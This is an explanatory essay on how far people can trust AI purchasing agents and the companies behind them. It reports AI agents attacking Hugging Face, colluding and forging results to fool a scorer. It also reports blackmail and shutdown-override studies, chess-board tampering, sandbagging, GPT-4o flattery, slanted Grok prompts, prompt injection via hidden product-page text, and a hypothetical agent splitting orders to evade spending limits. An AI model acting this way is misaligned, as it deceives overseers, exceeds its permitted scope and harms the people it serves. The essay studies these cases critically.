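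Ward and colleagues also tested the definition on OpenAI's language model GPT-4. When a user who feared he was having a heart attack asked about aspirin, GPT-4 told him to call for emergency help. When he added that an ambulance was on its way, it recommended the aspirin, which suggests that it had intended to get him help. GPT-4 also translated French instructions for making an explosive, but refused when the user added that he already knew how to make it. Strangely, the definition taken literally implies that GPT-4 had been trying to teach him. Ward and colleagues suggest that the extra sentence may have revealed what the text was about, or may have changed how GPT-4 weighed being helpful against avoiding harm. The owner would face the same difficulty with Northgate, because whatever she tells the agent may change more than the one outcome she meant to hold fixed.

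The behavioural version of the test also covers a very wide range of systems. A thermostat passes because it stops heating a room that something else has warmed. So the test can show which outcome a system's behaviour is organised around without showing that the system has a mind.

### Characters and the model that plays them

A language model can write in the voice of almost any character, so it is harder to tell whose aims its behaviour reveals. In *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023) distinguish the *simulator*, which is the model plus the procedure that picks each next word, from the *simulacra*, the characters it produces. Many characters are possible at any point, but only a few are likely. In their view, a conversational AI system is "role-play all the way down". When the purchasing agent writes that it wants a good price for the firm, it is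 playing the conscientious buyer described in its system prompt.

This gives the owner good reason not to take the agent's friendly sentences as evidence of good character, but it shouldn't reassure her much. The model learned from text about every kind of human behaviour, presumably including that of many dishonest buyers. Shanahan and colleagues concede that once role-play has real effects, through email for example, it matters less whether a system is acting for itself or only playing a character that does. If the agent plays a buyer who pads his orders, the firm still pays for the extra paper.

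Some philosophers defend using words such as "believes" and "wants" literally for AI systems. In *Going Whole Hog* (2025), Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever start from ordinary observations, such as a chatbot answering a question, and argue that answering implies knowledge, knowledge implies belief, and action implies intention. They think it is a mistake to dismiss these conclusions because the system is "just" predicting words. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024), Simon Goldstein and Benjamin Levinstein argue that language models meet the main conditions philosophers have set for representing the world, but find the evidence on whether the models have stable dispositions to act inconclusive.

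Stability matters most to the owner. If the agent's preference for Northgate disappears when she rewords an instruction, it is hardly an agenda, but if it persists across instructions and tasks, she has a problem, whether the preference belongs to the model or to a character the model keeps playing.

### What AI agents did in 2025 and 2026

By mid-2025, researchers had reported many cases in which AI systems appeared to pursue unwanted aims. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025) describes many of these reports before criticising them. In a fictional scenario, a model blackmailed an employee. Models sometimes overrode a command to shut down. OpenAI's o3 model tried to rewrite the board in 74% of its chess games against a powerful opponent. Another study found that a model did worse on a test after learning that a high score would prevent its release.

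In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on computer-security problems broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI invited three outside researchers to investigate: two from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) concluded that the agents seemed to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked.

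About 1,200 agents that should have been working separately had found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Many had problems that, by accident, couldn't be solved in the permitted way. To prove it had solved a problem, an agent had to obtain a secret string of text, and within hours the agents had found a way to produce the strings without solving anything. But they expected the scorer to read the record of their work and fail any agent that had cheated, so they looked for ways to fool the scorer and hoped to find clues at Hugging Face.

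These events resemble Ward and colleagues' test, although nobody planned them that way. The agents attacked Hugging Face even though they could already produce the strings, so getting the strings can't have been a sufficient reason for the attack. The attack makes more sense if they wanted a passing score. They were also wrong about the scorer, because OpenAI had never set up the check they expected. An observer would have had to start from what the agents believed the test was to predict what they would do, as Dennett's stance recommends.

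OpenAI instructed the agents to use only one specified weakness in the target software and told them that any other approach would fail. Their written reasoning shows that they recognised the attack as out of scope and joined because they thought it would help the group find a way to cheat. So the aim behind the attack didn't come from OpenAI's instructions. Training may have produced it, and requests from other agents may have contributed, since one researcher told the investigators that the agents had learned to collaborate in some kinds of training. Wijk and colleagues couldn't determine where the aim came from, because the agreed scope of the investigation excluded how training had led to the behaviour.

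### What the sceptics say, and how much of it still applies

Summerfield and colleagues at the UK government's AI Security Institute compare research on AI "scheming", the covert pursuit of unwanted goals, with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes language. A chimpanzee called Washoe became famous for signing "water bird" when she saw a swan. The psychologist Herbert Terrace later recorded every session with his own chimpanzee, Nim, whose celebrated sentences included a sixteen-sign plea for an orange. When Terrace reviewed the tapes, he found that the trainers had been prompting Nim's signs without realising it.

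They see similar faults in the AI research. Some of it relies on anecdotes that lose details in the retelling. GPT-4 became notorious for trying to hire a worker through the website TaskRabbit and telling him it was blind, but a researcher had suggested the website and done the browsing. Many studies also lack a proper comparison. If a model does badly on a test after researchers tell it to do badly, it may simply be following instructions. Other results seem alarming only because of the scenario. A model told both to finish its sums and to shut down has conflicting instructions, and nobody would see a threat to humanity if it wavered in the same way over a harmless choice, such as between two desserts.

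Summerfield and colleagues also object to papers that describe models as "pretending", or as understanding that they are scheming. They compare a language model to a skilled actor, who can play a gangster convincingly without revealing what he believes or how he would behave offstage. This comparison works less well for a purchasing agent with a payment account, because playing its role means actually spending the firm's money.

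Some of these criticisms don't apply to the Hugging Face incident. Nobody wrote a story to tempt the agents, and OpenAI hadn't built its main model to demonstrate bad behaviour. The evidence also isn't limited to one memorable exchange, because Wijk and colleagues had about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files. Of the 533 agents that had been using the message board for at least four hours when the attack began, over 90% quickly joined in.

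But the investigation lacked controls. Ideally, someone would give the same agents a full description of the scorer in advance and see whether they left Hugging Face alone. Wijk and colleagues couldn't do this because OpenAI had locked away the main model after the incident. The technology news site The Decoder reports that METR wants investigators to be able to rerun models in similar situations and to remove parts of the training data to see how the behaviour changes.

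The evidence about motive is weaker than the evidence about conduct. It comes from the agents' written reasoning, and Summerfield and colleagues warn that such text may only partly reflect what determines a model's output. There was also far too much of it for three people to read in six days, so Wijk and colleagues relied heavily on AI agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the attack. They found that the model often adopted the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript it was analysing. In The Indian Express' *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*, Wijk calls its analysis "very credulous". He and his colleagues didn't catch it lying, but weren't confident that they would have noticed if it had. According to Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026), Greenblatt had no strong reason to expect sabotage from it this time, but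 thinks that probably won't be true for investigators in future.

It seems safe to conclude that the agents did something OpenAI hadn't asked for and had ruled out in its instructions. It is less certain why they did it. METR's explanation fits the order of events, but nobody has tested it by changing one factor and running the agents again.

### A third source of agendas

Summerfield and colleagues don't deny that training can produce unwanted aims. Developers train agents partly by *reinforcement learning*, in which each attempt earns a score and training strengthens whatever behaviour scored well. If the score only roughly matches what the developer wants, training can strengthen unwanted behaviour as well. A purchasing agent that practised on simulated orders might learn that finishing an order counts as success and stopping to ask a question doesn't. In the owner's firm, it might then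 report that a brand meets the specification when it only nearly does, or split a £1,400 order in two to get under the £1,000 limit, even if nobody at the vendor wanted it to.

An aim like that would be a hidden agenda. The main difference from a crooked buyer's agenda is that the buyer knowingly conceals his, while an aim that a system picked up in training may go undisclosed because nobody knows about it.

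In the Hugging Face incident, the agents worked on ways to falsify the records of their actions. In the cases that Wijk and colleagues saw, they did this to fool the automatic scorer, not people, and they seemed uninterested in disguising their written reasoning. Yet The Indian Express reports that they had been hacking into systems for two months without anyone realising.

AI systems may therefore lack the kind of intentions that betrayal requires and still have agendas that don't come from people. The purchasing agent may have no conscious intentions but still have a *learned objective*, an aim that its behaviour consistently serves as a result of training, whether or not anyone chose it. The evidence for such aims comes mostly from difficult tests and invented scenarios, so it gives little idea of how common they are in routine purchasing software. But it is strong enough that the owner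 should consider the developer, the deployer and the training itself as possible sources of an agenda.

The developer is still responsible for what its training produces, as Duenser and Douglas would insist. But the owner can't discover a learned objective just by asking the vendor about its interests, because the vendor could answer every question honestly and still be wrong about its own product. This is one reason researchers have begun to audit models for hidden objectives.

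## Finding out whose interests an AI system serves

Even an honest vendor may not know what goals the purchasing agent learned in training, but it does know how it makes its money. The owner has a more ordinary reason to ask about that, since Northgate may be paying to have the agent favour it.

### Friends, services and double agents

In *AI and Trust* (2023, revised 2025), the security technologist Bruce Schneier made the best-known case for finding out whose interests an AI product serves. He distinguishes *interpersonal trust* from *social trust*. People have interpersonal trust in a friend because they know the friend's intentions and expect the friend to act on them. Social trust is confidence that strangers, whose motives are unknown, will behave reliably and predictably.

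Morals and reputation support interpersonal trust, while laws and security technology support social trust. A friend might deliver a parcel as a favour, but a company like FedEx can't run on favours. An Uber passenger knows nothing about the driver's character, but she knows that the company is tracking them both and that each will rate the other. Such systems can serve millions of people because they apply the same rules to everyone, but this also makes them inflexible and builds in any prejudices in the rules. Much of what Schneier calls social trust is what Baier would call reliance, although a passenger whose driver robbed her could reasonably feel betrayed.

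Schneier argues that people mistake services for friends because they use the word "trust" for both. Companies encourage the mistake with mascots and chatty social media accounts, and they profit from it. Sellers pay for some of the places in Amazon's search results, though someone searching there may feel that the site is working for her. Schneier calls such a service a *double agent* because it also secretly works for its owner.

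He expects AI to make this worse. People talk to AI systems in ordinary language, so they will tend to treat the systems as people. They will also tell a personal assistant more than they told a search engine, and they may have no real alternative to using one. In his 2023 essay he adds that people expect a thing to be the same inside as it appears on the surface, which is roughly true of other people. An AI system talks like a person, but it is a corporate product with training and instructions that the user can't see. If a chatbot recommends a hotel, the user can't tell whether the hotel is the best deal for her or whether the AI company got a kickback. The owner has the same problem with Northgate.

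The 2025 version gives much more space to outsiders who tamper with a system. Schneier thinks these *integrity attacks*, which corrupt a system's data or output, will be the main security problem of the next decade. One kind is *prompt injection*, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the system will read. A paper supplier could put invisible text on its product page telling any AI agent to choose its brand. The purchasing agent might then serve an interest neither the vendor nor the developer knew about.

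Schneier doesn't expect the market to fix this, so he wants governments to require transparency and security, with penalties large enough to deter violations. In 2023 he also proposed that companies running AI assistants should be legally required to act in their users' best interests, the *fiduciary* duty that doctors, lawyers and accountants have to their clients. In both versions he calls for public AI models, which universities, non-profits or governments would build and be politically accountable for. He wants the law to bind the people and companies behind AI systems, not the systems, because they "don't have agency".

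The last point is sound as a view about who should be held responsible, but Schneier's accusation that the European Union makes the opposite mistake seems unfair, because its AI Act mostly places duties on the organisations that provide and deploy AI. His claim about agency is also too strong if it means that people choose everything a system aims at, because the attack on Hugging Face suggests that they don't. He allows that there may not always be someone responsible for what an AI system does, but expects that there still will be in the near future.

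He is also harder on companies in the later version. In 2023 he wrote that they are as immoral "as the law and their reputations let them get away with", but in 2025 he left out the law and their reputations. The earlier wording is more useful to the owner because it suggests looking at what a vendor has to lose. A vendor with thousands of business customers would lose a great deal if one of them discovered a kickback, while one that expects to close within a year might not care.

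### Trusting the developer instead of the product

If the owner looks into the vendor and likes what she finds, she might trust the purchasing agent because she trusts the people who made it. Jacovi and colleagues call this interpersonal trust by proxy. They observe that people who have suffered discrimination have more reason to trust AI tools from teams that represent them. But they leave this kind of trust out of their model of trust in AI, because it is directed at a person or a team.

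Their test for warranted trust is whether the user's trust could change if someone secretly made the system worse. They therefore conclude that the test doesn't apply to trust between people. A person who is able and willing to keep a promise can still fail because he has caught a cold, and it is hard to say whether that makes him untrustworthy. They report that sociologists tend to judge trust between people by whether anyone betrayed it for this reason.

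The owner can still use the idea behind the test. She could ask herself whether she would find out if the vendor started taking commission from Northgate next month. If nothing she sees would change, her confidence doesn't depend on the vendor's motives. It may come from the salesman's manner, just as people can trust software because it looks attractive.

Even if she is right about the vendor's motives, those motives may not carry over to the product. In *Intentional machines* (2022), a defence of trust in medical AI, Georg Starke and colleagues argue that AI systems express their makers' intentions, so it makes sense to examine a system's intentions along with its reliability and competence. A hospital could reasonably want to know whether a company designed a diagnostic tool to catch disease early or to save money on scans. Joshua Hatherley disagrees with Starke in his doctoral thesis,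 *Data over dialogue*. The difficulty with Starke's position is that a developer's concern for patients doesn't make the software care about them, and a well-meaning developer can still build a tool that harms patients.

Jacovi and colleagues say that the developer's intent appears in the system as the capability to keep particular contracts. For example, a vendor that cares about privacy may build a purchasing agent that keeps the firm's bank details secret, and the owner can check whether it does.

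A vendor's bad intentions probably shape its agent's behaviour more reliably than its good ones do. The vendor may need only one line of instructions to make the agent favour Northgate, but to make it serve every customer well, the vendor has to get the training, the instructions, the price data and the payment system all right. Evidence of a bad motive is therefore a strong reason to avoid the product, while evidence that the vendor means well is only a weak reason to rely on it.

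### Where an interest can enter

An interest can influence the purchasing agent's choices in at least five ways, most of which the owner would hardly notice.

| Route | Who can see it | What a user would notice |
|---|---|---|
| Training data and reward | The developer, which may still misjudge the effect | A general manner or leaning, spread across many answers |
| Written behaviour rules | Anyone, if the developer publishes them | Refusals and habits that match the rules |
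| The deployer's system prompt | The deployer, and others if it publishes the prompt or the system reveals it | An odd change of subject if the instruction is crude, and probably nothing if it is subtle |
| Ranking and sponsorship | The company that runs the ranking, and partly those who pay it | A label on an advertisement, but nothing if payment quietly changes the order of results |
| State requirements | Anyone can read a published law, but only officials and the company may know how it works in practice | Refusals or gaps on particular subjects |

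Written behaviour rules are the easiest of these to inspect. The February 2025 version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* forbids its models to steer users in pursuit of an agenda of their own. Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models lets businesses restrict what Claude does for users but not turn it against them. The owner can learn from such rules what the developer wants, but not whether the model follows them. In the next two cases, the companies say they got behaviour they didn't want.

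### The flattering update to GPT-4o

In late April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. Users quickly noticed that it praised almost anything they wrote. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April and explained what had gone wrong in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, published on 2 May. According to OpenAI, besides flattering users, the model validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

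OpenAI had combined several changes that each looked helpful. One was an extra reward in training, based on whether ChatGPT users had clicked thumbs-up or thumbs-down on an answer. People sometimes prefer an agreeable answer to a better one, and OpenAI thought the changes together had weakened the main reward, which had been limiting flattery. Its automated tests looked good, and users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no pre-launch test specifically for flattery and released the update anyway. It later called that the wrong decision.

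This doesn't fit Schneier's picture of the double agent very well. A flattering chatbot might keep people coming back, which would benefit OpenAI, but OpenAI withdrew it within days and said nobody had intended the flattery. The company is the main source on its own motives, so that claim deserves some caution. Still, the approval clicks are a plausible explanation for the flattery even if nobody intended it.

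The purchasing agent could go wrong in the same way. If the vendor trained it on how satisfied staff were with its reports, it might learn to write reassuring ones. The owner would then read that every order had gone well, and might not find out that the toner didn't fit until after everyone else knew.

### The changes to Grok's instructions

Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, answers questions from users of the social network X. In February 2025, users discovered that Grok's system prompt included an instruction to ignore sources saying that Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. Igor Babuschkin, one of xAI's founders, said that an employee had made the change without asking anyone, and xAI reversed it.

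On 14 May, Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to questions about unrelated subjects, such as baseball. In a statement on X the next day, xAI said that someone had made an unauthorised change to Grok's prompt, directing it to give a particular response on a political topic. The company promised to publish Grok's system prompts, stop employees changing them without review and set up a round-the-clock monitoring team.

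Grok went wrong again in July, when it praised Hitler in posts on X. xAI apologised on 12 July and blamed an update, active for 16 hours, to the code around the model. The update had activated several instructions, including one not to be afraid of offending politically correct people. xAI said these instructions had made Grok more likely to echo users' extremist posts.

People noticed these changes because the results were strange. An instruction to prefer Northgate when two offers are close would not have produced any strange sentences. The known cases therefore probably overrepresent clumsy changes, and they don't show that users usually catch a slanted prompt.

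Reading the system prompt doesn't always help either. Also in July, the programmer Simon Willison asked the new Grok 4 model which side it supported in the conflict between Israel and the Palestinians. It searched X for Musk's opinions before answering, although Willison found no instruction to do so in its system prompt. According to xAI, the model reasoned that it had no opinion of its own but that, because xAI had made it, it should find out what xAI or Musk had said. Nobody seems to have told Grok to defer to Musk on this subject, but a user who took the answer as impartial would have been just as misled as if someone had.

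### Advertising and sponsored answers

In January 2026, OpenAI announced that it would test ads in ChatGPT, and in February it began showing them to adults in the United States on its free plan and its cheapest paid plan. The ads are labeled and appear below the answer. OpenAI says that they don't influence ChatGPT's answers and that advertisers don't see people's conversations. Anthropic announced in February that Claude would carry no ads and that no advertiser would influence its answers. Google had already put ads in the AI-written summaries at the top of its search results.

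A label shows the user where the ad is, but she has to rely on the company to tell her whether the answer above it is independent.

Shopping features make it even harder to tell whose interests an AI system serves. When OpenAI began letting users buy things inside ChatGPT in September 2025, merchants paid it a fee on each completed purchase. OpenAI said that the fee didn't affect which products ChatGPT showed. But when several merchants sold the same product, ChatGPT ranked them partly by whether they had enabled OpenAI's checkout. OpenAI said this was to improve the user's experience, and buying without leaving the conversation is convenient, but it also favoured the merchants whose sales earned OpenAI a fee. An outsider couldn't tell from the rankings whether convenience or the fee mattered more, and perhaps nobody at OpenAI had to choose between them.

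Experiments suggest that people are bad at noticing paid influence in conversation. For *GenAI Advertising* (2024), Brian Jay Tang and colleagues built a chatbot that worked product ads into its answers and tested it on 179 people. Some participants saw no ads, some saw labelled ads, and some saw unlabelled ads. Participants struggled to spot the ads and rated the answers with unlabelled ads more highly. When they learned about the ads, they found the ads manipulative and intrusive. The sample was small, and the experiment measured opinions of the chatbot rather than later purchases, so it doesn't provide an estimate of how much hidden ads would affect spending.

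In a larger experiment, reported in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (Maurice Jakesch and colleagues, 2023), 1,506 people wrote about whether social media is good for society, some of them with an AI writing assistant that the researchers had set up to favour one side. Those with a slanted assistant were about twice as likely as people who wrote without help to agree with it in their writing, and their answers to a survey afterwards leaned the same way. Most didn't notice the slant. The owner would probably be harder to persuade about the price of toner than many people are about social media, but she won't read the agent's comparisons as closely as someone writing an essay reads an assistant's suggestions.

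The purchasing agent also reads advertisements itself. In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025), Amine Allouah and colleagues had AI agents shop in a mock online store and randomly varied the products' positions, prices, ratings and labels. The agents tended to avoid products marked as sponsored and to choose ones that the store endorsed. All the models favoured the top row, but they differed in which column they favoured. Sellers could also win a substantial share of sales by rewording a product description to suit the agents.

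These results are partly reassuring, since an agent that penalizes sponsored products is harder to advertise to than most people. But a store usually decides which products to endorse and which to put in the top row, and it can sell both endorsements and placement. If Northgate paid for either, the purchasing agent might choose it even if the agent's vendor and developer were honest and its instructions were unbiased.

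### What governments require

Governments can also put their interests into a system. China's rules on generative AI services, which took effect in August 2023, require content to uphold "core socialist values", and Chinese chatbots commonly refuse to discuss the killings around Tiananmen Square in 1989. In July 2025, President Trump ordered US federal agencies to buy only language models that meet his administration's standards of truth-seeking and ideological neutrality. The order applies only to government purchases, but a developer that wants those contracts may find it cheaper to adjust one model for everybody than to maintain two.

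A state requirement may be public, and the user may approve of it. If the purchasing agent refuses to order from a company under sanctions, it serves the government's interest and also keeps the owner out of court. The problem arises when she can't tell that a requirement has shaped a result. When the agent refuses an order, she at least knows that something is missing, but she has no reason to look if it silently leaves a supplier out of its comparison.

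### Whether a company can have a motive

All this assumes that a vendor or a government can have an interest. The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit argue in *Group Agency* (2011) that groups can have motives, partly because a group's decisions can differ from those of its members. Some people would say that only the individuals in a group have motives.

Suppose the vendor has three directors and a policy of accepting commission from suppliers only if it is both legal and harmless to customers. Ann thinks it is both, Ben thinks it is legal but harmful, and Carla thinks it is harmless but illegal. If they vote directly on whether to accept the commission, Ben and Carla will vote no. But if they vote separately on whether it is legal and whether it is harmless, a majority will say yes to each question, and under its policy the company will accept commission that most of its directors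 would refuse.

So a company can have the kind of motive that matters to the owner, a lasting aim that shapes what it does. This motive shows in what the company charges for, what it pays bonuses for and which complaints it acts on. The owner's experience of people is of limited use in detecting it. The salesman may be sincere when he says that the agent has no favourites, because nobody told him about the deal with Northgate. Schneier also warns that people sometimes mistake an organisation for its spokesperson.

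Spreading a decision over many people also makes it harder to say who is to blame. Helen Nissenbaum called this the problem of "many hands" in *Accountability in a Computerized Society* (1996), borrowing the phrase from earlier work on government. In the GPT-4o case, millions of users rated responses thumbs-up or thumbs-down, some engineers turned the ratings into a reward signal, others combined it with further changes, and managers decided to release the result despite the testers' doubts. Most of them acted fairly reasonably, and it would make little sense to blame a user for clicking thumbs-up on a compliment.

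OpenAI is still the obvious party to answer for what happened, however blame is divided within the company, because it chose the reward, had the testers' warnings and could have stopped the release. The purchasing agent involves more than one company, and each could blame another. The owner is better off if one of them, most naturally the vendor she pays, agrees to answer to her for all of it. The vendor can then pursue the developer or the marketplace.

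### How far people trust AI's makers

The public seems to share Schneier's suspicion. Euronews' *AI has failed to win people's trust. Its makers?* (2026) reports that people trust AI's makers even less than the technology. Financial Express' *70% young Americans distrust AI’s biggest names* describes a survey of 1,088 Americans aged 18 to 34 by CNBC and the polling company Generation Lab. Most respondents did not trust each of nine technology leaders to act responsibly on AI. The share who distrusted a leader ranged from 65% for Satya Nadella of Microsoft to 81% for Alex Karp of Palantir, a data-analysis company.

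That survey can't show that people trust the makers less than AI, since none of the reported questions is about trust in AI itself. Wilkins (2026), in *Young People Hate AI CEOs So Passionately*, points out a similar problem with comparing its results on executives and on data centres. Nadella's 35% trust and 65% distrust also add up to 100%, which leaves no room for people who had no opinion of him. Anadolu Agency's *Young Americans increasingly wary of AI* (2026) reports that 52% of the 3,488 American adults surveyed by the Pew Research Center in June 2026 were more concerned than excited about AI. That doesn't help much with the comparison, since someone can be concerned about AI precisely because she thinks it works well enough to take her job.

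Quinnipiac University's 2026 poll of 1,397 American adults comes closer, because the same people answered questions on both subjects. The Decoder's *Americans are using AI more than ever while trusting it less* reports that 21% trusted information from AI most of the time or almost always. Only 5% thought that the organisations driving AI development represented their interests, while 47% said they didn't. Accuracy and interests are still different subjects, and the owner needs to keep them apart, since someone can think that a chatbot is usually right and still doubt that its maker represents her interests.

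People also seem to judge companies task by task. In a survey of 1,566 registered voters reported in Veleonis' *America's AI Leaders Built the Case for Scale Before Earning Public Trust* (2026), 54% named Google as the company they trusted most for online search. Only 10% named it for developing AI responsibly, but it still came first out of eight companies because 59% chose none of them or were unsure. Veleonis has an interest in reporting low trust, since it sells advice on public opinion to companies with that problem.

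Some of this distrust has little to do with AI. *Trust in tech companies dropped globally* (Jones, 2026) reports that the public relations firm Edelman found trust in technology companies had fallen by 3 percentage points, but trust in nearly every other kind of institution had fallen too. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic and whom about three-quarters of the young Americans distrusted, gave a similar explanation. *Opposition to AI Goes Beyond Data Centers* (Common Dreams, 2026) quotes him calling the public's view of AI "fundamentally a crisis of trust". He wrote that people have for decades suspected companies and governments of always looking for a new way to exploit them.

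The owner can't learn from any of this whether her vendor deserves trust. Unpopular executives can sell honest products, and most of the people in these surveys have never seen a purchasing agent's accounts. She will learn more by tracing where the money goes than by judging anyone's character.

### Who earns money when the agent chooses a supplier

For a single order of paper, the list might look like this:

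- **The supplier** makes the sale. It has a reason to pay for favourable treatment, to reword its product pages for AI agents or, if it is dishonest, to hide instructions in them.
- **The marketplace or search site** where the agent looks may take a percentage from the seller, and may also charge for a better position.
- **The vendor** collects a subscription from the firm. It may also collect commission, rebates or referral fees from suppliers.
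- **The developer** usually charges the vendor by the amount of text that the model reads and writes, so it earns more when the agent takes more steps. If the order goes through the developer's own checkout, it may earn a fee on the sale as well.
- **The payment company** typically takes a percentage of the order. It gains from larger orders but usually has no reason to prefer one supplier.
- **Someone in the firm** may gain too. Whoever keeps the list of approved suppliers can still put a cousin on it.

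The vendor's position matters most, because the vendor writes the agent's instructions. Suppose the vendor charges the firm £600 a year, and Northgate offers the vendor 2% of every order. If the agent spent its full limit of £5,000 a week at Northgate, the commission would be £100 a week, or £5,200 a year. The vendor would then earn almost nine times as much from the supplier as from the customer it is supposed to work for.

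The firm would lose more than the vendor gained. Northgate charges £50 for paper that costs £46 elsewhere, so the firm overpays by £40 on a £500 order, while the vendor's share is only £10. The purchasing agent's contract already forbids this. But the agent could use its discretion over unfamiliar brands to find fault with the £46 paper, or it could fail to find that offer. Either way, Northgate would be the cheapest supplier left, and the order would look correct in the firm's records.

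## Checking what developers and deployers disclose

The owner can't learn from the firm's records whether the vendor takes commission from Northgate, so somebody has to tell her. She can ask the vendor, but a dishonest vendor would deny it.

Openness works differently in a company than in a person. A salesman can sincerely repeat something false, and a dishonest vendor can write a web page about putting customers first as easily as an honest one can. But companies also leave more records than people do. A commission would appear in the vendor's bank statements and in Northgate's accounts, and several employees would know about it. An organisation is therefore open to the extent that it lets outsiders see the records that would expose a false statement.

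### What each kind of disclosure can show

| Disclosure | What it can show | What it leaves out | Who can check it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour rules and system prompts | What the company wants the system to do | Whether the system does it, and whether the published prompt is the one in use | Anyone can compare behaviour with the rules, but only the company or an auditor can confirm the prompt |
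| Model reports | Test results and known risks for one version | Tests that the company didn't run or didn't report | Outside researchers, if they can get the test materials and the same version |
| Funding and sponsorship | Who pays the company, and for what | Informal favours, and payments through a third company | Auditors who can see the accounts, and whoever made the payment |
| Incident reports | What went wrong and what the company did about it | Incidents that nobody noticed or reported | The people affected, and investigators who have the logs |
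| Access for outsiders | Whatever the outsiders may examine | Whatever the agreed scope excludes | The outsiders, on everyone else's behalf |

Outside access is the strongest of these, because someone other than the company chooses what to look at. It still has limits. For example, the investigators of the Hugging Face attack couldn't examine the agents' training.

Customers usually get much less than that. Help Net Security's *AI adoption is outpacing the safeguards around it* (2026) reports that developers increasingly offer models only through a connection they control and rarely release their training code. A firm choosing a product then has only the documentation and whatever it can observe for itself.

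### Scoring developers on disclosure

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), by researchers from Stanford, Berkeley, Princeton and MIT, tries to measure how open AI developers are. This third edition of the index scored 13 developers of *foundation models*, the large general-purpose models that other companies build products on. A developer could earn one point on each of 100 indicators. Of these, 34 cover what went into the model, such as data and computing power, 30 cover the model and its release, and 36 cover how people use it and how the company deals with problems.

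Seven companies wrote their own reports for the index. The researchers compiled the other six from public documents, with help from an AI agent whose findings they checked by hand. Two people independently scored each indicator, and they agreed on 89.4% of the 1,300 judgements. The companies could then dispute or clarify their scores, and this process raised the scores by almost ten points on average.

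The final average was about 41 out of 100, compared with 58 in 2024 and 37 in 2023. IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's history, while xAI and the image company Midjourney scored 14 each. Mistral's score fell by 37 points in a year, Meta's by 29 and OpenAI's by 14. Amazon, Anthropic and Google each lost six points or fewer.

Only part of the 17-point fall reflects less openness. The researchers kept 9 of the 100 indicators unchanged, wrote 55 new ones and made several of the rest stricter, so a company could have disclosed as much as before and still lost points. Companies also co-operated less. According to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), 30% of contacted companies agreed to write a report, down from 74% the year before, and a company can reveal things in its own report that no outsider would find. But AI21 Labs, one of the highest scorers, did become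 less open about its training. It disclosed the computing power, energy use and carbon emissions in 2024 but not in 2025.

A high transparency score doesn't mean a model is good, as Exame's *Transparência das empresas de IA despenca de 58 para 40 pontos* (2026) points out. It doesn't rule out a hidden agenda either, because none of the 100 indicators covers advertising, referral fees or commission. A developer could score 100 while selling placement in its model's answers.

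The index is more useful to the owner on other subjects. Wan and colleagues checked whether each developer publishes a log of changes to its model, which matters to her because the purchasing agent's contract covers only the version she tried. They also found that no company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the tests whose results it reported. A model may do well on a test because the questions were in its training data, so she should be wary of a vendor that advertises its model's scores.

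Companies that sell mainly to businesses were much more open than the others, especially about what went into their models. Perhaps business customers ask more questions before they buy. Wan and colleagues put most of the variation down to how much each company cares about transparency, and they don't expect the market to improve matters on several of the worst subjects. (Klyman took a job at Google in October 2025. The paper discloses this and adds that a colleague independently reviewed his contributions.)

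### Promises that companies kept or withdrew

Anthropic is the best-known recent case of a company going back on a promise. In 2023 it published a *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which required stronger safeguards for more capable models. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the company's original statement that the policy "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety procedures couldn't keep up. Anthropic dropped that commitment in the third version, which took effect on 24 February 2026. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, written for the research organisation GovAI, Williams and Freund call the third version the most significant update to the policy so far.

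Anthropic (2026) gave three main reasons for the rewrite:

- It had hoped that clear danger thresholds would persuade other companies and governments to act. In practice it often couldn't tell whether a model had crossed one. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, for example, but this didn't establish that they were dangerous.
- Governments had moved slowly, and political attention had shifted towards competitiveness and growth.
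- One company might not be able to meet the strictest requirements alone. A report by the research organisation RAND had described the highest level of security for model files as currently impossible.

Anthropic's new *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) also argues that if one developer paused while the others carried on, the least careful companies would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. The company therefore separated what it plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It now publishes safety goals, which it calls "nonbinding but publicly-declared", and grades its own progress towards them. It also promises a report on the risks of its models every three to six months, with outside review in some circumstances.

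The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, objects that Anthropic has basically replaced hard commitments with arguments that it finds reasonable itself. The description is fair, although Anthropic kept some commitments that apply when it is confident that its competitors are doing the same.

The argument about competitors is serious, but Anthropic had competitors in 2023 too. A promise to pause matters most when it is hard to keep, and Firstpost reports that the company cited "heightened competition" in explaining why it would no longer keep this one. Anthropic wrote that the situation it feared hadn't yet arisen, so it withdrew the promise before it had to choose between pausing and falling behind. Withdrawing the promise openly was better than breaking it in secret, but anyone who had relied on it still lost it.

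Anthropic at least made the change easy to find. Its web page of old policy versions offers marked-up copies of the next three revisions, though not of version 3.0 itself. By 8 July, Anthropic had revised the policy four more times.

The vendor of a purchasing agent could drop a promise much more easily, by deleting a sentence from its website. The owner is safer if the promise is in a signed contract that doesn't let the vendor change the terms whenever it likes.

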